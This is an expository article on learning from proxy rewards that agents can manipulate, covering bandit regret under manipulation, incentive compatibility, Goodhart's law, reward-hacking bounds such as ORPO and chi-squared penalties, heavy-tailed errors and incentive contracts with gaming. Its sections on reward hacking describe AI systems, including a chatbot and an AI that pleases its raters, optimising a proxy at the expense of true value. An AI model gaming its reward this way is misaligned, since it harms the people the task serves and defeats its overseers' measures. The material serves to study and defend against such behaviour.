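# Learning from proxy rewards that agents can manipulate: regret and incentive guarantees

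## The setting: a principal who learns from a stand-in for what it values

In learning from a proxy reward, a decision-maker searches for the best option by trial and error but observes only a substitute for what it values. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, consider a review site such as Yelp that recommends one restaurant to each visitor. The site wants to send visitors to restaurants with good food and service, and it judges quality by the ratings they leave. Each restaurant wants as many recommendations as possible. It can get them by cooking well, but it can also raise its ratings with discounts and free dishes, without improving its food or service.

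The site is the principal, the party that learns and decides, and whose payoff counts. The restaurants are agents, which have their own aims and whose behaviour affects what the principal sees or gets. The quality of a visit is the true payoff, r. The rating is the proxy, r̃, and the amount α by which a restaurant shifts it is manipulation, so r̃ = r + α. An online marketplace is in the same position as the site when sellers trade coupons for good reviews, and so is a company training an AI system that learns to please the people who rate its answers.

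Research on the problem offers two kinds of guarantee. Regret bounds, from machine learning, limit how much payoff the principal loses while it learns. Incentive guarantees, from economics, concern whether agents will truthfully report what they know and act as the principal recommends.

### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The standard model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit. A principal faces K arms, here the restaurants, for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards vary around an average the principal does not know. The principal needs to try arms other than the one with the best record so far, since a better arm may have had a poor start, but trying every arm equally often wastes rounds on arms that are plainly worse.

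The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, handles this trade-off with a single score per arm. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analysed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the principal tries every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward of arm i so far + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where t counts the rounds so far and nᵢ the times the principal has picked arm i. The square root is a margin for error, wide for an arm with few trials and narrower with each new one. UCB therefore picks an arm either because it has paid well or because the principal knows little about it.

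Regret is the payoff of the best fixed arm over all T rounds minus the payoff the principal obtained. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB picks an arm whose average is Δ below the best at most 8 ln T / Δ² times in expectation, plus a small constant. After that many picks, the arm's margin has shrunk to Δ/2, so UCB picks it again only if one of the observed averages falls outside its margin, which rarely happens. Each pick adds Δ to the regret on average, so the arm contributes about 8 ln T / Δ in total. Regret therefore grows sublinearly, meaning slower than T, and the loss per round goes to zero. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret in this problem must grow at least logarithmically.

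### From proxy regret to true regret

The rewards in that theorem are the ones the principal observes. A review site that runs UCB on ratings therefore has a guarantee about ratings. To find out what it implies for the quality of visits, let b be the arm with the highest true payoff and c the arm that the site chooses in a given round. Adding and subtracting the proxies gives, with every sum running over the T rounds,

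Σ (r(b) − r(c)) = Σ (r̃(b) − r̃(c)) + Σ (r(b) − r̃(b)) + Σ (r̃(c) − r(c))

True regret equals proxy regret, plus the total by which the proxy understates the best arm's value, plus the total by which it overstates the values of the chosen arms.

Suppose a site picks one of two restaurants, A or B, in each of 1,000 rounds. A visit to A is worth 0.8 on average, and a visit to B is worth 0.6. If the ratings are accurate and the site picks A in 950 rounds, it loses 0.2 in each of the other 50, for a total of 10. Now suppose B's discounts raise its average rating to 0.9, so the site picks B in 950 rounds. False reviews that lower A's rating to 0.5 would have the same effect on the site's choices.

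| Situation | Proxy regret against A | Understatement of A | Overstatement of chosen arms | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate ratings, A picked 950 times | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B inflated to 0.9, B picked 950 times | −95 | 0 | 285 | 190 |
| A deflated to 0.5, B picked 950 times | −95 | 300 | −15 | 190 |

The identity is exact when proxy regret is measured against the truly best arm, A. The site collected 95 more in proxy reward than A would have, so its proxy regret by this measure is −95. Bandit theorems use the arm with the best observed rewards as the benchmark, which in both manipulated cases is B. The site missed B in 50 rounds and lost 0.1 in proxy reward each time, so its proxy regret in the usual sense is 5. Replacing −95 with 5 makes the right-hand side an upper bound on true regret. True regret can therefore be 190 even when proxy regret is an excellent 5.

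A longer horizon does not help. Over a million rounds with average ratings of 0.9 for B and 0.8 for A, the UCB theorem limits the expected number of times the site picks A to about 11,060. True regret is then at least 197,700, out of the 200,000 the site would lose by recommending B every time. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) prove a general version in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*. If the true payoff of the arm with the best proxy is Δ below the highest true payoff, any rule with sublinear proxy regret has a true regret of at least TΔ, less a term of order √(T ln T). A low-regret theorem about r̃ implies nothing about r until something controls the last two sums.

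Papers count different kinds of regret, depending on what the principal receives. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) discusses a variant in which the learner both observes and receives the altered reward. Proxy regret is then the right measure, and Exp3, an algorithm for rewards that follow no fixed distribution, keeps it to order √T at any level of alteration. *CRIMED* (2023) assumes that alteration affects only the observations and counts regret in unaltered rewards. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) does the same, on the ground that regret in altered rewards may not show how good the choices were. Regret in unaltered rewards also suits the review site, which does not value ratings for their own sake.

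### Four ways in which a proxy can err

The mildest error is unbiased noise, as when one diner is in a bad mood and another is easily pleased. The site may well favour a restaurant that has had lucky ratings, but the error in the next rating is independent of that luck. The last two sums then have an expected value of zero, and ordinary bandit theorems already allow for their spread.

A fixed error does not average out. Ghasemi and Crowley write an evaluator's signal as the true payoff plus a systematic bias plus noise, where the bias may come from laziness, hostility or a habit of approving whatever the learner already prefers. The total understatement of the best arm and the total overstatement of the chosen arms can then both grow in proportion to T, though they may cancel. If every restaurant's rating is 0.1 too high, the first total is −0.1T, the second is 0.1T, and they cancel. Bias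 does harm when it differs between arms by enough to change which one ranks first.

When manipulation is limited by a budget, agents can change the proxy by at most B in total. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) defines this total as the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, added up over all rounds. Each of the last two sums is then at most B, so true and proxy regret differ by at most 2B, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*.

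A small budget does not guarantee a small true regret, because manipulation can also make the first term large. The UCB theorem assumes that each arm's rewards keep the same average throughout, and an attacker who sees each pick before altering the reward can break this assumption with a small budget. The attacker pushes A's rating below B's whenever the site picks A. UCB soon picks A only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to alter a rating. Wang and colleagues state the general result that a budget of the same order as a rule's regret without attacks is enough to make its true regret linear. Restaurants that can alter only their own ratings are far less dangerous. Feng and colleagues prove that UCB's true regret then stays sublinear as long as the budget does.

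If agents can manipulate the proxy without limit, no rule that relies on the proxy alone can guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose that A is worth 0.8 and B's ratings average 0.9. B may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.6 and inflate every rating by 0.3. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the site must choose B equally often in both. Always choosing B loses 0.2 per round if the ratings are inflated, and always choosing A loses 0.1 per round if they are accurate. The best compromise, choosing B in a third of the rounds, still loses T/15 over T rounds in either case. To do better, the principal needs a signal that agents cannot alter, or a way to make manipulation unprofitable.

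### Honesty and obedience

Whether an agent gains from manipulation depends on what the other agents do, and economists analyse such situations using the concept of equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, also use an approximate version, in which an agent can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, since it is best for an agent whatever the others do.

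The general model comes from *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982). Agents have private information and take actions that the principal cannot control. The principal announces a plan, collects the agents' reports, and recommends actions according to the plan. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for every agent to report truthfully (honesty) and take the recommended action (obedience).

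In the lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Myerson shows that a reasonable plan can fail this test because honesty is not an equilibrium. A mediator asks a seller and a buyer what an object is worth to them and, if a trade would benefit both, sets the price halfway between their answers. The buyer's value is $100 or $20 with equal probability. If the buyer answers honestly, a seller who values the object at $0 and says so will sell at $50 or $10, for an expected profit of $30. By claiming a value of $80, the same seller trades only when the buyer's value is $100, at a price of $90, for an expected profit of $45.

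Obedience has a similar arithmetic. Visitors to the review site are agents too, since they can ignore its advice. Let θ stand for what the site knows and the visitor does not, μ(θ) for its prior probability, π(a | θ) for the probability that the site recommends action a when it knows θ, and u for the visitor's payoff. The recommendations are obedient if, for every action a that the site recommends and every alternative a′,

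Σ μ(θ) π(a | θ) (u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)) ≥ 0

with the sum running over θ. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) imposes this condition on a single agent. For several agents, Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, requires the same of each on the assumption that the others follow their own recommendations. Work on information disclosure calls the property persuasiveness. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, relax it by letting the action an agent takes fall short of the best one by some δ.

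Suppose a new restaurant is good with probability 0.3. A visit is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, while a visit to a familiar restaurant is always worth 0.5. Without advice, visitors choose the familiar one. The site has full information about the new restaurant and recommends it whenever it is good, and with probability q when it is bad. A visitor who receives that recommendation should follow it only if 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7q × 0.5 ≥ 0, so q can be at most 3/7.

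Incentive compatibility must ensure that an agent can't gain by lying and disobeying together, as well as by doing either alone. For example, a restaurant might gain nothing by overstating its capacity if it then served everyone the site sent, and nothing by turning diners away after an honest report, yet gain by doing both. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) restates Myerson's condition to exclude this. An agent must expect at least as much from reporting honestly and obeying as from making any false report and then taking whichever action is best for it. In some models, including the one with linear payoffs in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022), it is enough to check honesty and obedience separately.

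The revelation principle lets theorists concentrate on incentive-compatible plans. For any equilibrium of any institution, even one in which agents lie or disobey, a mediator given everyone's information could work out what each agent would have reported and finally done, and recommend that action directly. No agent would gain by lying to this mediator, because the recommendations already reflect the lie that served that agent best.

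The principle does not rule out worse equilibria under the same plan. Whitmeyer proves that, when agents lack information about the game, considering only plain obedient recommendations is safe in every such game only if the designer assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. To prove this, Whitmeyer constructs games in which recommendations alone leave two agents unsure of their roles, so they can coordinate on a bad outcome. Also revealing the roles removes that outcome.

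### Low regret without obedience, and obedience without low regret

Regret adds up the principal's payoff over all rounds, so a limited number of bad rounds does little harm. Obedience concerns the agent's payoff and has to hold at each recommendation. UCB achieves low regret but can easily fail obedience. It will sometimes send a visitor to a restaurant with a mediocre record because the estimate of its quality is still uncertain, and a visitor who wants a good dinner tonight has no reason to go. The regret theorem assumes that the agent follows the recommendation. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) explicitly separates the two requirements. Its algorithm first estimates the receiver's beliefs, without requiring its messages to be persuasive in each period, and then switches to a scheme that is persuasive for every belief close to the estimate. Total regret is of order log² T.

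Low regret also gives agents no reason to be generous or truthful. Braverman and colleagues study arms that can keep part of each reward for themselves. For any rule with low regret against worst-case rewards, they construct a case with an approximate equilibrium in which the principal's total income grows more slowly than T. The principal's regret stays low because, given what the arms handed over, always choosing the best single arm would have earned little more.

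The opposite failure can occur without strategic behavior. When a site recommends the familiar restaurant to everyone, its recommendations are obedient, because visitors learn nothing from them and expect 0.5 there and 0.3 at the new one. If the new restaurant is good, each visitor loses 0.5, and the site never learns that it is good.

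## What optimising an imperfect proxy costs when nobody manipulates it

Ratings can mislead a review site even if no restaurant tries to inflate them. Diners may underrate unfamiliar food or overrate any place with a good view, and collecting more ratings does not remove these errors. People often call the loss from maximising an imperfect proxy Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The possible loss depends on how close the proxy is to the true payoff, which researchers have measured in several ways.

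### A fixed error per arm

Suppose each arm's average proxy lies within e of its true payoff. If arm A is worth Δ more than arm B, and Δ is below 2e, the proxy can rank B above A. With e = 0.1, for example, restaurants worth 0.80 and 0.70 can have average ratings of 0.72 and 0.78. A site that runs UCB on these ratings has linear regret in true payoff, just as it would if the restaurants had manipulated them.

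As under unlimited manipulation, no other rule that uses only the ratings can avoid linear regret in every such case, because different true payoffs can produce identical ratings. If both restaurants' ratings average 0.75, A may be worth 0.80 and B 0.70, or the other way round, and any rule loses at least 0.05 per round on average in one of the two cases. In general, the unavoidable loss over T rounds is ΔT/2.

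The arm with the best proxy is at most 2e worse than the best arm, so a site that maximises ratings loses at most 2eT plus what it loses while learning. If the best arm leads all others by more than 2e, it also has the best ratings, and the usual logarithmic regret guarantee applies.

A bound of this kind helps only if the proxy is roughly right everywhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that in many realistic cases the proxy is arbitrarily wrong in some situations, and they propose a measure of closeness that allows for such errors.

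### Correlation under a reference policy

The setting is reinforcement learning, where each action affects which state the system enters next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true payoff rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on speed alone learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

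Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ask only that proxy and true payoff have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions of a reference policy, here normal human driving. They speak of reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true payoff than the reference policy. Their theorem bounds the improvement over that policy, with both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

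χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It is the average ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's frequency for each state and action, weighted by the new policy's frequencies, minus 1.

The proof of the bound starts by subtracting r times the standardised true payoff from the standardised proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour can raise the remainder's mean by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true payoff.

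Even when the proxy is good, the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement if a site selects on it too hard. Suppose the reference policy recommends restaurants at random, and the site switches to recommending at random from the top-rated share α, so that χ² = 1/α − 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed ratings, choosing from the top tenth raises the average rating by 1.75 standard deviations. The penalty is 1.31, so true quality rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. Choosing from the top hundredth raises ratings by 2.67, but the penalty is 4.34, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, though quality may still be higher than under random choice.

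Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, ORPO, which maximises the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². They tested several penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. In the chatbot environment, the proxy was a small model of human preferences, and a larger model provided the true payoff. The table gives median true payoffs. KL divergence, the usual penalty in chatbot training, grows more slowly than χ² when a policy does things the reference policy rarely does.

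| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
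| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true payoff fell below the reference policy's in all five settings. Penalising actions alone helped little with insulin dosing, because the effects of slightly smaller doses add up until glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states and actions, so the penalties differ only in the type of divergence. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, since each figure comes from the penalty strength with the best true payoff, and a principal could not observe the true payoff in practice.

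The theorem does not cover policies that do things the reference policy never does. Its bound can also be too loose to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both proxy and true payoff, yet the bound is never above zero. A learner that maximises the bound then gains nothing by leaving the reference policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, later worked out the exact worst case over all true payoffs with correlation r:

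true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the top tenth of restaurants, this raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.50 to 0.52. The two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. It does change which policy a cautious learner prefers. Policies trained on the new bound had better worst-case payoffs than ORPO's across five environments, as expected, because the method optimises the worst case directly.

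### The angle between proxy and true payoff

A principal can estimate a correlation from the reference policy's behaviour, but the estimate gives no information about behaviour outside it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a measure that covers every policy, the angle between the proxy and true payoff vectors. A payoff vector contains a number for each action in each state. A policy's vector records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and its expected payoff is the inner product of the two vectors. The angle is measured after removing the parts of the payoff vectors that do not affect how they rank policies. If the angle is zero, both rank all policies in the same order.

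This geometry explains why the true payoff often rises at first and then falls. A system that improves the proxy by the steepest route starts by moving in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between that direction and the true payoff's is below 90°, the true payoff rises too. But no action can have a frequency below zero, so the system reaches a boundary and has to turn along it. The new direction may be more than 90° from the true payoff's, in which case the true payoff falls.

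To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each world they drew a true payoff at random, then made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second random payoff. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true payoff peaked and then fell. That share depends on how they drew the payoffs, and isn't an estimate of the risk for a carefully designed proxy.

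If the principal knows that the angle is at most θ, it can stop in time. Some true payoff within that angle falls when the system moves from policy A to policy B exactly when

(proxy of B − proxy of A) / distance from A to B < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

where the distance is between the two policies' vectors. The left-hand side equals the length of the proxy vector times cos φ, where φ is the angle between the move and the proxy. A true payoff that lies a further θ away is more than 90° from the move if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. With θ = 30°, the principal should stop once a step brings less than half the proxy gain, per unit of distance, of a move straight along the proxy. When this ratio shrinks from step to step, as it does on the steepest route, the first such point has the best worst-case true payoff on the whole path.

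In the same simulated worlds, the stopping rule prevented every fall in the true payoff but gave up between 10% and 44% of it on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule halts optimisation as soon as any possible true payoff would decline, even if nearly all the others would still improve. In roughly four-fifths of cases the true payoff would never have fallen, so stopping early could only reduce it. The loss was smaller for small angles, but a principal who assumes too small an angle may get no protection. To estimate the angle, the principal needs some way of evaluating the true payoff directly, such as expert judgement.

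### Heavy tails

A proxy that correlates very highly with the true payoff can still be a poor guide when the principal selects only the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a principal who keeps the top share α of a large pool of candidates. The proxy is the true payoff plus an error, which is independent of the true payoff in most of the paper's results. The effect of shrinking α depends on the tails of the distributions of the true payoff and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

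If true payoffs and errors are both normal, then as selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and true payoff among the selected candidates falls very slowly to zero, while their average true payoff keeps rising. If true payoffs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average levels off when errors are exponential. When errors follow a power law, which has much heavier tails, the average rises and then falls back to that of the whole pool, because candidates end up being selected almost entirely for large errors in their scores. If true payoffs also follow a power law and have the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly reflect real merit and the proxy works well.

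As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation. That is about half the pool for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Under this rule, selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

If a proxy's errors are independent of the true payoff, selecting on the proxy may bring no benefit, but it can't make the selected candidates worse on average than a random draw, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to be selected. Errors that depend on the true payoff can make the selected candidates worse than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of true payoff, but heavier tails where the payoff is worse. As selection tightens, the average true payoff of the selected candidates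 falls without limit.

They also simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer what it has already shown them. The proxy understated the strength of this effect and had a correlation of 0.8 with the true payoff. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest proxy value had a true payoff of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They regard the result as only suggestive because the model is so simple.

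A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), shows that heavier tails do not always mean more harm when the error can depend on the true payoff. If both are normally distributed and the true payoff varies more than the error, selection still raises the true payoff without limit, whatever the correlation between them. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low true payoffs, and selection drives the average true payoff to zero, its minimum. The decline is faster when the tail is lighter. The principal therefore needs to know which candidates have large errors, as well as how common those errors are.

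Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe an earlier result that, with a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed proxy, some policy always has an arbitrarily high proxy value, a small penalty and a low true payoff. The χ² bound avoids this problem as long as the variances are finite, because its proof assumes nothing else about the tails.

### Proxies that leave something out

A principal often knows that its proxy omits some of what it values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, all of which the principal values. An AI system optimises a proxy that depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. In their example, a content platform values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but its proxy includes only revenue and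 engagement. The system keeps reducing diversity and well-being as long as this yields any gain in revenue or engagement, much as a worker paid for measured tasks may neglect unmeasured ones.

Their theorem gives a condition under which this makes the principal arbitrarily worse off. The condition is that, for every level u of true payoff, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, completely optimising any such proxy brings the true payoff below any given u, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this result to hold for every proxy and every u.

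The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those worth at least u. From there, the system can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy value, so it must be worth less than u. The same is true of every later state, because the proxy value keeps rising until it reaches its maximum.

Diminishing returns satisfy the condition if payoffs and resource use add up across attributes and each further unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Those assumptions are reasonable for many problems. The assumption that an omitted attribute can fall as far as the theorem requires is less plausible. On the content platform, the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other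 two. The true payoff is then 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split, so the loss is substantial but limited. The theorem also assumes that the system optimises to the end and that the principal never revises the proxy.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop the division into attributes and ask how much information about the true payoff any fixed proxy must contain to be safe. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. The system has an accurate model of its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

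They define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The first is the best expected true payoff of a policy chosen without any information, V₀. For example, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best expected true payoff from an objective chosen without any information, V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

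To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true payoff. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with the stated probabilities, and it is large when safe outcomes are rare. To find p, take for each outcome the probability that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The largest of these is p. It enters because the principal doesn't know in advance what will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify enough safe outcomes for at least one to be within reach.

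The size of this requirement depends on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suppose that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy is infeasible depends on those estimates as much as on the theorem.

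It also assumes that the payoffs of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one, which is not true of people's preferences. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal payoffs, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. This is plausible for narrow groups, but if the true payoff depended mainly on a few broad features, such as whether the power stays on, a capable system could reach a good group in almost any environment and the requirement would be small. The theorem also assumes that the true payoff is independent of what is attainable, although people have arranged much of their environment to make good outcomes easy to reach.

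Weaker optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some degree of optimisation together achieve more than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true payoff. They prove only that such a combination exists, so the principal still has to find it.

Another remedy is to revise the proxy. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the principal can regularly replace the proxy with one built on the attributes it currently values most per unit of resources. The principal's true payoff then keeps rising until those attributes no longer stand out from the rest on that measure, provided that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. If the system also leaves every omitted attribute untouched, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best feasible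 state. But the system would then have to protect attributes that the principal omitted because it could not list them all.

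## Paying and scoring agents on a measure they can inflate

A proxy's error doesn't depend on how much weight the principal puts on it unless people manipulate the proxy, which they have reason to do once their pay or prospects depend on it. A small bonus for pupils' test scores may lead teachers to prepare lessons better, while a large one may lead them to drill pupils on old papers or to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

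### How strongly to reward a partial measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom study an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A teacher, for example, divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and skills such as creative thinking, which it does not. Pay is a fixed wage plus a slope b times the test result. The fixed wage only determines how the two parties share the gains. The best slope therefore maximises the value of the teaching, minus the cost of the teacher's effort and the cost of exposing the teacher to luck in the results. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, that slope is

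b = (B₁ − B₂ C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of luck in the test.

The numerator shows why a bonus can backfire. The teacher's pay doesn't reward the unmeasured skills, so the teacher works on them only until further effort becomes a burden. Each extra hour on test skills takes C₁₂/C₂₂ hours from the other skills, and the principal loses B₂ for each hour taken. Suppose B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and an hour on the test displaces half an hour of other teaching. The best slope is then only 0.25, even with a perfectly accurate test. If B₂ is above 2, the formula gives a negative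 slope. A negative slope doesn't work when agents can freely lower their measured results, so in that case the principal should pay no bonus. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best slope is higher than the test skills alone would justify.

A fixed wage can be the best way to pay even an agent who does not mind risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the builder can switch effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into it. The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy working up to a point.

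Prendergast (1999) uses such models to predict that complex jobs, in which people can easily shift their effort, will typically have no explicit performance pay. Fast-food chains roughly fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives. They also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This is less useful against gaming, because the person who does the measured work is usually the one who can inflate the measure.

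*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines contracts that reward something other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally do not provide ideal incentives, even for an agent who does not mind risk, because the agent works hardest when effort most improves the measure, which may not be when effort is most valuable to the principal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, or misalignment with the objective, and the risk it imposes on the agent.

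### A contract with gaming, worked through

This small model, constructed here for illustration, leaves out risk to isolate distortion. In each round an agent chooses useful effort e, at a cost of e²/2, and gaming effort g, at a cost of g²/(2k), so a larger k makes gaming cheaper. The true payoff is e and the proxy is e + g. The agent earns b per unit of the proxy, plus or minus a fixed amount set so that the job is just worth taking. The principal therefore covers the cost of both kinds of effort.

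The agent maximises b(e + g) − e²/2 − g²/(2k), which gives e = b and g = kb. Net of effort costs, the true payoff is

b − b²/2 − kb²/2 = b − (1 + k)b²/2

The true payoff is highest at b = 1/(1 + k), where it equals 1/(2(1 + k)). A principal that mistakes the proxy for its payoff instead maximises (1 + k)b − (1 + k)b²/2 and chooses b = 1 for every k. The true payoff is then (1 − k)/2, so the mistake lowers it by k²/(2(1 + k)) per round. All payoffs in the table are net of effort costs.

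| k | Best slope | True payoff at best slope | True payoff at slope 1 | Proxy payoff at slope 1 | True loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

When gaming is difficult, a principal loses little by ignoring it. At k = 1 the bonus has no net benefit, and above that a flat wage would be better. The proxy payoff keeps rising with k, so the bonus appears most successful at the values of k where it does the most harm.

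Now suppose the principal does not know k and learns the slope by trial and error over T rounds. As with the inflated restaurant ratings, sublinear proxy regret then means linear true regret. A round with slope b adds (1 + k)(1 − b)²/2 to proxy regret. If total proxy regret is R, most slopes must therefore be close to 1, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality true regret is at least

T k²/(2(1 + k)) + R − k√(2TR/(1 + k))

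With k = 1, 10,000 rounds and a proxy regret of 100, for example, true regret is at least 1,600.

The angle that Karwowski and colleagues used to compare proxies with true payoffs also measures the distortion in this model. Rescaling gaming so that one unit costs as much as one unit of useful effort makes the cosine of the angle 1/√(1 + k), so the angle is 45° at k = 1 and 63° at k = 4. The highest attainable true payoff is half the squared cosine.

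If the principal is also unsure how hard the useful work is, it cannot learn how to correct for gaming just by varying the slope b. Suppose useful effort e costs the agent e²/(2h). The proxy is then (h + k)b and the best slope is h/(h + k), but varying b reveals only the sum h + k. An agent whose measured output responds strongly to a bonus may be good at the job or at gaming, and the principal needs separate evidence of the true payoff to tell which.

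### Scoring people who respond to the score

Lenders, universities and employers also reward people for measured features, by offering loans, places and jobs. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules for people who can change their features. In the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016 and Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) summarise in *Causal Strategic Classification*, a person with features x sees the principal's rule f and switches to the features x′ that maximise

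f(x′) − c(x, x′)

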